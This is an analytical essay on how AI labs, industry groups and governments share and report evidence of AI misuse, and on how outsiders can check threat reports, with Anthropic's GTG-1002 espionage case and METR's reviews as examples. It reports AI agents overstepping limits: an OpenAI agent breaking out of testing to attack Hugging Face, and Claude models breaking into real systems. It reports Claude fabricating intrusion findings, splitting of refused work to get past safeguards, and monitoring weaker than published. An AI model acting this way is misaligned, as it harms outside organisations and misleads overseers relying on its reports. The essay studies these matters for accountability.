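The labs' formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. At first it briefed researchers at member firms on material the others had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In March 2025, after a year of work on scope and legal protections, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share unpublished information. It covers:

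- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Examples include threat actors, attack methods and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

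The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to use the information they receive for only nine purposes, including improving threat detection, profiling threat actors, researching safety and fixing their own security flaws. The list does not include warning a victim, a platform or the police. If a lab learned through the forum that someone was attacking a hospital, it would presumably need the sender's permission, or its own evidence, before warning the hospital.

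In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research. The report gave no figures and mentioned no operation that a member had stopped because of another member's warning. Its examples suggest that members have mostly helped each other secure their models. This helps prevent misuse but does little to identify the people responsible.

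DeepSeek, Alibaba and Hugging Face are not members of the forum. In February the forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. Developers of open models may end up with a separate channel. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

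### Attacks on models and attacks made with them

The forum's definition of a threat concerns attacks on models, but most cases in the labs' threat reports are attacks on other people, made with the help of a model. The table applies the definition literally to cases described earlier.

| Case | Does it fit the definition of a threat? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivist using stolen API keys | Yes. This is unauthorised access. |
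| Iranian malware developer who split refused work into small tasks | Probably, if splitting up the work counts as manipulating the model. |
| Russian spies who attacked hotel WiFi | Only if using Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve counts as unauthorised access. |
| French advertising agency running false news sites | No. It appears to have been an ordinary customer asking for articles. |
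| Kenyan account writing political tweets | No, for the same reason. |

The Russian case shows that coverage depends heavily on what "unauthorised" means. If it includes customers in countries that a lab has excluded, most Chinese, Russian and Iranian state activity on Claude would be covered, whatever the harm, but a propagandist doing identical work in Nairobi or Paris would not be. The Frontier Model Forum has not published its interpretation, and its *FMF Information Sharing* page uses the same wording as the original announcement.

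The other two categories fill only part of the gap. A lab that saw Claude run most of an intrusion could share that fact as a capability of concern. That report would describe what the model can do, but the other labs would also want to know whose account it was.

The members evidently expected to share some evidence of misuse, because the permitted uses include systems that detect "potential misuse". They can also talk outside the agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did about Kenya. But the agreement's legal protections are designed for the categories it lists and may not cover a tip about political tweets.

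### Distillation

The labs have been more willing to cooperate against distillation, where they are the victims. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans to share information about it through the forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute. They planned to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models and report them publicly.

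Distillation fits the forum's definition better than propaganda does, since it usually involves accounts opened under false pretences. Sharing evidence should also work fairly well against it. A company that can switch to a second pool of Claude accounts after a ban, as Alibaba did, can also move to ChatGPT, but OpenAI might recognise the new accounts if it knows how the old ones behaved.

Evidence about a distiller is difficult to share because the distiller is also a paying customer. The evidence can reveal who buys from a lab, how much they use and perhaps what they pay, which antitrust law discourages competitors from telling each other. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But FDD explains that they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect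 prices. If three competitors shared evidence and then all refused to serve the same company, the refusal could also look like a boycott. FDD suggested that the two agencies issue a new statement on distillation.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum similarly asked a House subcommittee in June for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. The forum's members would benefit from that guidance, but the law on sharing is unclear, and FDD pointed this out independently.

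### American government channels

Labs already talk to the US government privately. Meserole testified that many have voluntary arrangements with it, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task as working with AI developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. Outsiders can't see how much evidence of misuse passes this way.

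The government also depends on published threat reports. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The report's summary gives two examples of AI-assisted attacks and credits both to industry reporting. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the GAO could print, but the examples Congress received were ones that companies had already chosen to make public.

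**AI-ISAC.** An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a hub where organisations in one sector, such as banking or water, exchange warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first built around a technology instead of a sector, and would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on their findings. Of the planned government channels, it comes closest to what is needed for sharing evidence of misuse.

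Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters in February 2026 that the planned AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. In April, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) was still urging the administration to speed the project up. IT-ISAC, the technology sector's existing information-sharing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the centres that already exist.

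President Trump ordered the creation of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in June 2026. On 15 July the White House announced it as a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Treasury runs it, with contributions from CISA, the defence department and others. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that it was already receiving reports and prioritising fixes when the White House presented the details.

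Gold Eagle handles software flaws, so it covers only some of what threat intelligence teams find. When Google caught criminals with an exploit for an unknown flaw, the flaw would have been suitable to submit, but not the evidence that an AI model had helped develop the exploit. The phishing emails, surveillance tools and propaganda in the labs' reports don't fit at all. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that existing channels could probably be copied for some AI threats, but that it was too early to know whether phishing with AI tools was "still phishing" or something different.

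In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council where government and infrastructure operators had discussed threats, as FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts. It set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, 15 months later. The old council protected participants from antitrust and regulatory consequences for what they said in meetings, but ANCHOR-CI does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

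This matters mostly for victims. A hospital group that describes an intrusion there admits it to its regulators and perhaps its competitors. If it stays silent, a lab that saw the attacker's side of the operation may never learn how the attack ended. Health-ISAC has an interest here because its members want the protection. The new structure does have the advantage of allowing working groups on particular topics, and Andersen noted that the old council's charter had never explicitly covered cybersecurity.

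The White House also has an AI task force. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), its vice chair spoke on 12 November about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to get infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. But CISA, the agency that deals with those providers, has been missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle without CISA.

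In a 17 November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, including CISA. The letter concerns attacks on software, and its list omits the social networks and messaging services where scams and propaganda appear.

### What the law allows companies to share

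American companies that exchange evidence about hackers rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government despite other laws, protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and exempts the exchange from antitrust law. In return, they must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Reuters noted that the act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

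Without the act, privacy law makes it harder for a company to share information with the government than with a competitor. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that provides communications services to the public may generally give account records, such as an email address, to another company. It may give them to the government only in certain circumstances, such as a court order, an emergency or the need to protect its own service. With some exceptions, it may not give the contents of messages to either. It is unsettled whether chatbot conversations count as communications under this law, but a cautious lawyer would probably assume that they do. European data protection law also requires a legal basis for sharing a user's personal data.

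The 2015 act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them. It therefore applies to evidence about the hotel WiFi attacks but not to evidence about the Kenyan tweets, which did not involve breaking into a system. It is unclear whether the act covers distillation, partly because it excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. FDD therefore proposed that Congress amend the act to cover AI companies' cooperation explicitly.

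The act may not be in force for long. It expired in September 2025 and has since gone through several short renewals and lapses. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress for a ten-year extension, which was in the House's defence bill but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wanted restrictions on CISA first because he believes the agency's past work on disinformation threatened free speech. The act was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it until 19 March, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

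Companies can keep sharing during a lapse, and many probably do. But each exchange then needs its own legal judgement, which takes time, and indicators go out of date quickly.

### What companies must report

Three laws require the developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to a government.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
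| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Closely similar incidents, after amendments that aligned it with California's law | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, whose rules for these models have applied since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; from two to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

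Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

The extortion and espionage cases in Anthropic's September report meet neither condition. Humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which is meaningful oversight by most readings. The financial damage was also probably below the $1 billion threshold. One victim lost millions of payment card records, but if each card cost a bank $5 to replace, ten million cards would cost $50 million.

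Influence operations and surveillance systems aren't on California's list of reportable incidents, however much harm they do. The biology cases might have involved expert-level help, but no harm had followed. None of the 44 cases, as Anthropic described them, appears to require a report. Some may also be excluded because the law applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and attackers often used Anthropic's smaller models.

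The European definition is broader and has no minimum number of victims. An incident counts if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms, and stealing Europeans' personal data could arguably breach laws that protect their rights. On that reading, the theft from the French retail chain might need a report. A lab's lawyers could reply that the thieves broke those laws and the AI system only wrote some code. Almost no misuse by outsiders would then need a report unless someone died or a power station stopped working. Which reading applies will depend on how the AI Office interprets the definition.

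CISA has been writing a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and in February 2026 Andersen expected an announcement about it within weeks. Under the rule, the government would learn of attacks that no lab had noticed. But the reports would contain little information about AI, because a victim usually can't tell which model the attacker used, if any.

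### Whether duties to report discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that legal duties can damage voluntary exchange, because companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements. The forum also warns that broad definitions would send officials too many trivial reports and that short deadlines would lead to unreliable ones.

The first worry has a plausible basis. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a lab discovers an incident, and a message to the forum could later be used to prove that date. A lawyer might well advise the lab to say less or to wait. But this applies only to incidents near the threshold. Telling a competitor about a click farm or a phishing group creates no new duty under California's law, so the law is a poor explanation for any reluctance to share ordinary cases.

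There is also little sign that companies were deterred from sharing after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The forum reported successful sharing in February, its members extended their cooperation to distillation in April, and in May it called the first year's results promising. But the forum publishes no figures, so outsiders wouldn't notice a modest decline.

Voluntary disclosure has a poor recent record for companies' own AI accidents. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters. Companies have more reason to hide their own accidents than their customers' crimes, so this is close to a worst case, but it is still a reason not to rely on goodwill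 for the most serious incidents.

The forum points to aviation as a model, and aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots and others can also report mistakes confidentially to a scheme run by NASA, and a pilot who does so promptly is generally spared a penalty for an unintentional violation. The two systems have coexisted since the 1970s because a different body receives the voluntary reports and making one can protect people from penalties. This supports the forum's advice to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but it doesn't suggest that mandatory reporting makes people less willing to share information voluntarily.

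Its warning about the volume of reports is stronger. In the earlier false-alarm example, about 1,000 of the accounts left after two checks belonged to innocent people. A law that required labs to report every suspected state operator at that point would put those 1,000 people on a government list, and officials would have to repeat the lab's investigation with less evidence.

The forum leaves less serious incidents to voluntary channels, and these would include nearly all the state misuse described in the labs' reports. But the forum's agreement covers such misuse only when it involves unauthorised access, manipulation of a model or a dangerous capability. The Kenyan tweets involved none of these. Anthropic learned of them because someone at OpenAI decided to tell it.

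## What outsiders can check in a threat report

When OpenAI tips off Anthropic about an account, Anthropic can search its own logs before it acts. Journalists, legislators, bank security managers and other readers of a published threat report have no such logs, so they have to judge a case from what the company chose to publish and what others have found independently.

How far they get depends on the kind of evidence. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

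| Evidence | What a reader can do with it | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion, such as "a state-sponsored group did this" | See whether it fits the rest of the report | Whether it is true |
| A description of how the attacker behaved | Ask whether the steps are plausible, and look for the same behaviour elsewhere | Whether this attacker took them |
| Published indicators of compromise | Search logs, look up a domain, compare other firms' lists | Whether AI was involved, and usually who the attacker was |
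| A match with another firm's independent finding | Compare accounts drawn from different records | Whatever only one firm could see |
| Confirmation by a victim or a government | Rely on someone with evidence of their own | The details they keep to themselves |
| Review by an outsider who has seen the private evidence | Rely on the reviewer's judgement of it | Whether the reviewer saw enough, and how independent they are |

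Readers can test an indicator themselves. They have to trust whoever provides an official confirmation or an outside review, though that source has better evidence and usually less to gain.

A single report can also contain claims at several of these levels. The claim that an attack happened tends to have the best support, because victims and security vendors keep their own records of it. Usually only the lab has the prompts, so the claim that AI did the work tends to have the least support. The accounts of UTA0388 by Volexity and OpenAI are a rare case in which evidence from two firms supported that claim.

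### What Anthropic reported about GTG-1002

The best-known dispute over a threat report began in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September, the company had detected that its programming agent, Claude Code, was being used by a group to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

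The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions", but it named no victims and did not explain how it validated the break-ins. The method matters because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Claude's claim in a log to have broken into a bank is therefore weak evidence that it did. There may also have been break-ins that Anthropic could not confirm.

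Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report gives no evidence for either description, such as working hours, language, servers or earlier campaigns. The claim therefore belongs in the first row of the table, as a bare assertion. Ten months later, Anthropic was far more open about its reasons for linking GTG-20006 to Russia.

### The 80 to 90 per cent

The report's most quoted figure is that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic did not define the unit. It referred to both "tactical operations" and "tactical work", and put the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". These could be very different things. Suppose a break-in takes 1,000 steps, of which 900 are probes by a scanning program. If an AI agent starts the scanner and people do everything else, a count of steps gives the AI 90 per cent, even though the scanner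 would have automated those 900 steps without any AI.

Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check of Anthropic's figure for the human share of the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in both examples is about 1 to 14 per cent. That is a little below Anthropic's overall range, which would make sense if people spent longer choosing targets and starting campaigns. The figure could well be an estimate of time, but Anthropic gave no formula.

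Anthropic gave two pieces of evidence. The first was the speed of the requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of them, at several per second. Anthropic's announcement originally said thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later. Nobody can type several requests a second, so if the logs are as Anthropic described them, software was sending the requests.

The request speed doesn't establish the 80 per cent figure, though. If 30 agents each send a request every ten seconds, together they send three per second, so the speed mostly shows that the group ran many agents at once. It shows little about how closely people had specified what each agent should do, and it doesn't show how long the activity lasted. At two per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes.

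The second piece of evidence was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic thought this confirmed that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for people to read. I'd expect the same pattern when a person pastes in a long log file and asks for a short summary, so this adds very little support for that conclusion.

A larger problem is that Anthropic, as it acknowledged, could see only what happened on Claude. If the attackers spent weeks building the software that ran the agents, or checked results by hand on their own machines, that work would not appear in Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work would be too low. Claude's fabrications suggest that the attackers did some work outside Claude. Anthropic wrote that they had to validate every result Claude claimed, and it is hard to see how they did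 so in the few minutes of review that the examples allow.

Anthropic also overstated the autonomy in its summary, which described an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Readers can check this against the report itself, which later describes people choosing the targets, approving the move from scouting to attacking, authorising the use of stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. The report is decent evidence that AI agents did most of the hands-on steps under a few people's direction, but the percentage is better read as an informed guess.

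Anthropic's admission of Claude's fabrications makes the rest of its account somewhat easier to believe. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reliability, and would probably have left the fabrications out of a story invented to advertise the model. But the admission was also somewhat useful to Anthropic. It presented the fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which is reassuring for the model's maker to report.

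### What the critics wanted

Security researchers objected mostly to what Anthropic's report left out. Kostas T, a consultant, complained that it gave defenders no indicators of compromise and no hint of how Anthropic made the attribution, according to the technology news site The Stack. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what a threat report normally contains: domains, file hashes, the addresses attacks came from, the tools used and a mapping to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. GTG-1002 relied mainly on open-source tools, but Anthropic described them only by type, such as "network scanners" and "password crackers".

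The Stack compared Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 unfavourably with Volexity's account of UTA0388, which came out a month earlier with indicators and a description of the group's methods. It also recalled an earlier Anthropic claim that outsiders had been able to test. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws by reading source code. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, went through the example and pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had been writing for non-experts. Heelan could find the mistake because Clinton had published enough to check, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002.

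Others doubted how autonomous the attack was. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group. Tentler asked why models would give attackers "90% of what they want" when everyone else had to put up with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

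Tentler's question has a fairly good answer. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often that work succeeded. The attackers got into a handful of 30 targets, and Claude hallucinated for them as it does for other users. An attacker can tolerate a high failure rate as long as trying again takes little effort.

Later events have also made the autonomy reported in the GTG-1002 case more plausible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's partner had set up the tests wrongly, so models that had been told they were in a simulation were on the open internet. One incident dates from January 2026, four months after GTG-1002. No attacker was directing the models, but they ran without the safeguards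 that public versions have, and one, an early version of a newer model, may have been more capable than the model GTG-1002 used.

### Whether indicators would have helped

The case for leaving out indicators such as file hashes is stronger than the critics allowed. A file hash is useful when the file is rare. A bank that finds custom malware on its network has almost certainly had an intruder, but a popular open-source scanner probably belongs to its own security team or a contractor testing its defences, since they use the same tools as intruders. An unmodified public tool has the same hash on every machine, so publishing it would have led defenders to investigate many innocent people.

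This argument holds for tools but not for servers. GTG-1002 needed machines to run its scanners and others to receive the signal that an exploit had worked. Anthropic could probably see some of their addresses in the commands that passed through Claude. By November those addresses were about two months old, and the group had good reason to abandon them once Anthropic closed the group's accounts. But an organisation that keeps its logs for a year could still have searched them for the addresses.

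The lack of server addresses in the report presumably mattered little to the affected organisations, because Anthropic had already notified them. It mattered most to people trying to verify the story. With the addresses, another vendor might have recognised the servers, tied GTG-1002 to a group it already tracked, and so confirmed or contradicted the attribution. The authorities working with Anthropic may have wanted the addresses kept quiet, but Anthropic gave no reason in the report for leaving them out.

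Leaving out the names of the tools is harder to defend. The tools were public, attackers already know them, and defenders could have used the list to work out which kinds of probing to watch for. Indicators such as file hashes wouldn't have answered djnn's question of how a security team is supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network. Timing details, like how quickly the agents moved from one machine to the next, might have helped.

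### GTG-1002 a year later

Anthropic briefly returned to the case in its September 2026 report, calling it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is more cautious than the unqualified description in the original report or the "high confidence" that The Stack quoted from the company at the time, though the difference may just be loose phrasing. Anthropic also changed the label to GTG-10002 to match its newer five-digit numbers.

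Anthropic's main new claim was that the way GTG-1002 worked had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Free software such as PentAGI, an open-source framework for running AI agents as hackers, now supplies much of what the group had to build for itself. This claim isn't independent support for Anthropic's earlier finding, because both come from Anthropic. Google's November 2026 description of attackers using several AI agents together is independent, but it supports the finding about this kind of attack, not about GTG-1002 in particular. It is now clear that such campaigns happen, but the public evidence for how much of the GTG-1002 campaign the AI carried out is still Anthropic's own analysis of its logs.

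Anthropic has also produced the ATT&CK mapping that djnn missed, though for many cases at once. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to ATT&CK techniques. The telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. The mapping lets defenders compare AI-assisted attackers with ordinary ones in the same terms. They can't use it to check whether Anthropic classified the accounts correctly, and the results' inclusion in Verizon's report doesn't mean that Verizon audited the data.

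### Indicators and prompts in the September 2026 report

The September report gives readers much more to check. Most of its hacking cases include indicators, such as the network addresses attackers used, domains they controlled, their Telegram groups and the places where they stored stolen data. Anthropic also named tools and malware and, according to the Associated Press story carried by WDBO, printed snippets of the malicious code and the prompts.

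An outsider can check a domain's registration date and usually its history, and other vendors may already have flagged it. If a company finds one of the report's IP addresses in its logs on a day when it lost data, it has learned something important about its own breach, and the match supports Anthropic's account. But the address shows only that somebody attacked from there, and it shows even less if it belongs to a shared VPN.

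The prompts bear directly on the AI's role, but a reader can't tell a real one from a fake or see what came before it. I don't think there's any reason to suspect Anthropic of forging prompts. They are useful for showing other labs what misuse looks like, but they won't convince someone who distrusts the company.

Influence operations are easier to check because the material they produce is public. But outsiders can't repeat the step that links this material to a particular account, as with the sham Russian think tank that OpenAI reported.

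### The S2T case

One surveillance case in Anthropic's September report concerns S2T, a company that sells surveillance technology. Anthropic's staff matched a system being built with Claude to a leaked S2T sales brochure from a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists that continues the work of reporters who have been killed or threatened. Anthropic presented the case as support for that investigation.

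Forbidden Stories published years before Anthropic looked at these accounts, so nothing Anthropic found could have influenced it. In one way, that makes this match better than one between two companies working at the same time, who may share information. OpenAI had evidently seen some of Volexity's work before it published on UTA0388, and Microsoft and Anthropic helped each other with the hotel WiFi attacks. The two kinds of evidence also make up for each other's faults. Surveillance companies are known to advertise things they can't deliver, but logs of someone building the system show that the brochure's claims were at least partly true.

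The brochure could still have influenced the attribution, since Anthropic's investigators knew about it when they assessed the activity. If the resemblance to the brochure was their main reason for connecting the user to S2T, it can't independently confirm that the user worked there. A rival could also have copied a leaked brochure. The most convincing link would be a detail that never appeared in the brochure, such as the name of an employee or a customer.

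### An official confirmation, of something else

Victims rarely want publicity, and governments tend to learn about attacks from sources they won't discuss. When a government does confirm a company's finding, it may confirm only a small part of it. An example from December 2026 concerns a discovery by AI labs rather than an attack.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without giving details, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the standards meant to replace today's encryption, but outsiders could not tell whether the warning referred to that research.

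The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's paper and concerned algorithms now in use. He added "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

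Anthropic and OpenAI then identified themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that unreleased models at both companies had found the weaknesses. The labs will not publish their methods, and they plan to switch their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

The British statement is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the NCSC doesn't sell AI models and would look foolish if cryptographers later found that it had vouched for a mistake. It did have some interest in the matter, since it has been trying to get organisations to adopt the new standards, and Whitehouse took the opportunity to tell them that the deadlines "aren't optional". Martin reported that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It isn't clear whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics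 themselves or relied on the NSA's check, so the two governments' statements may rest on a single check.

Whitehouse confirmed that the weakness was real but did not say who found it. The public evidence that AI models found it consists of the labs' own statement and the NSA's remark that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries. The evidence on GTG-1002 has much the same gap. A victim could confirm a break-in on the right date, but probably not how much of the work Claude had done.

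Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that the NCSC had assessed the research Anthropic published on 30 November. It concluded that the research did not threaten the new standards and that organisations should keep to their existing timetables. Anybody with the training could read the same paper and disagree. Threat reports can never be quite that open, because nobody can rerun a hacking campaign the way anyone with the method can rerun a mathematical attack. To confirm a campaign, an official needs the victims' records or the lab's logs.

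### Why the logs stay private

Publishing the full logs would be a second data breach, because they would contain the password hashes and account details that Claude copied from at least one of GTG-1002's victims. Even a redacted version would probably identify the victims, some of whom may not have told their customers about the attack.

Other attackers would also study transcripts to learn which requests Claude refused and which it carried out. The transcripts would reveal how long the group operated before anyone noticed, and perhaps how it was detected. Publishing conversations, even a spy's, may also worry a lab's ordinary customers, who have been told that few people can read theirs.

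These are good reasons not to publish the logs, but weaker reasons to withhold them from everyone. Auditors routinely read companies' private accounts, and AI labs have already begun to give outsiders another kind of confidential material.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe. These aren't threat reports, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking them, because the company bases its safety claims on evidence it won't fully publish.

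For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. They could also compare the report with and without its redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later model, judges the redactions against four criteria. This helps readers tell whether a missing passage matters.

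Evidence withheld from a public report can matter a good deal to an outside assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

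Even a careful reader of the public version could not have discovered that last finding. Every sentence might have been accurate and readers might still have overrated the monitoring. Threat reports could mislead in the same way. If a lab publishes the cases it caught quickly and withholds the ones it caught late, its monitoring will look better than it is, and checking the indicators of compromise would not reveal the omission.

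For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Later, in October, Anthropic announced that it had given four METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it had no veto over what they publish about risk.

The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to METR's wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative,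 to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to say so, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

So the reviewers now see much more, and the public sees a smaller share of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one trusts METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, too many friends at the labs and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which would probably force an accountant to give up an audit, and that it shares a building with some of them.

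I find METR's record more persuasive than its ties to Anthropic. It has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the company. In May, METR (2026) said that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do this repeatedly. But Gyges is right that Anthropic has power over METR. Anthropic can end the arrangement, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, whether or not METR has ever acted on it.

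Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent reviewer. The paper argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on a reviewer's opaque judgement, and that AI companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could verify or falsify. For example, even a reviewer with every log couldn't have verified the 80 to 90 per cent figure without first asking Anthropic what it was a percentage of.

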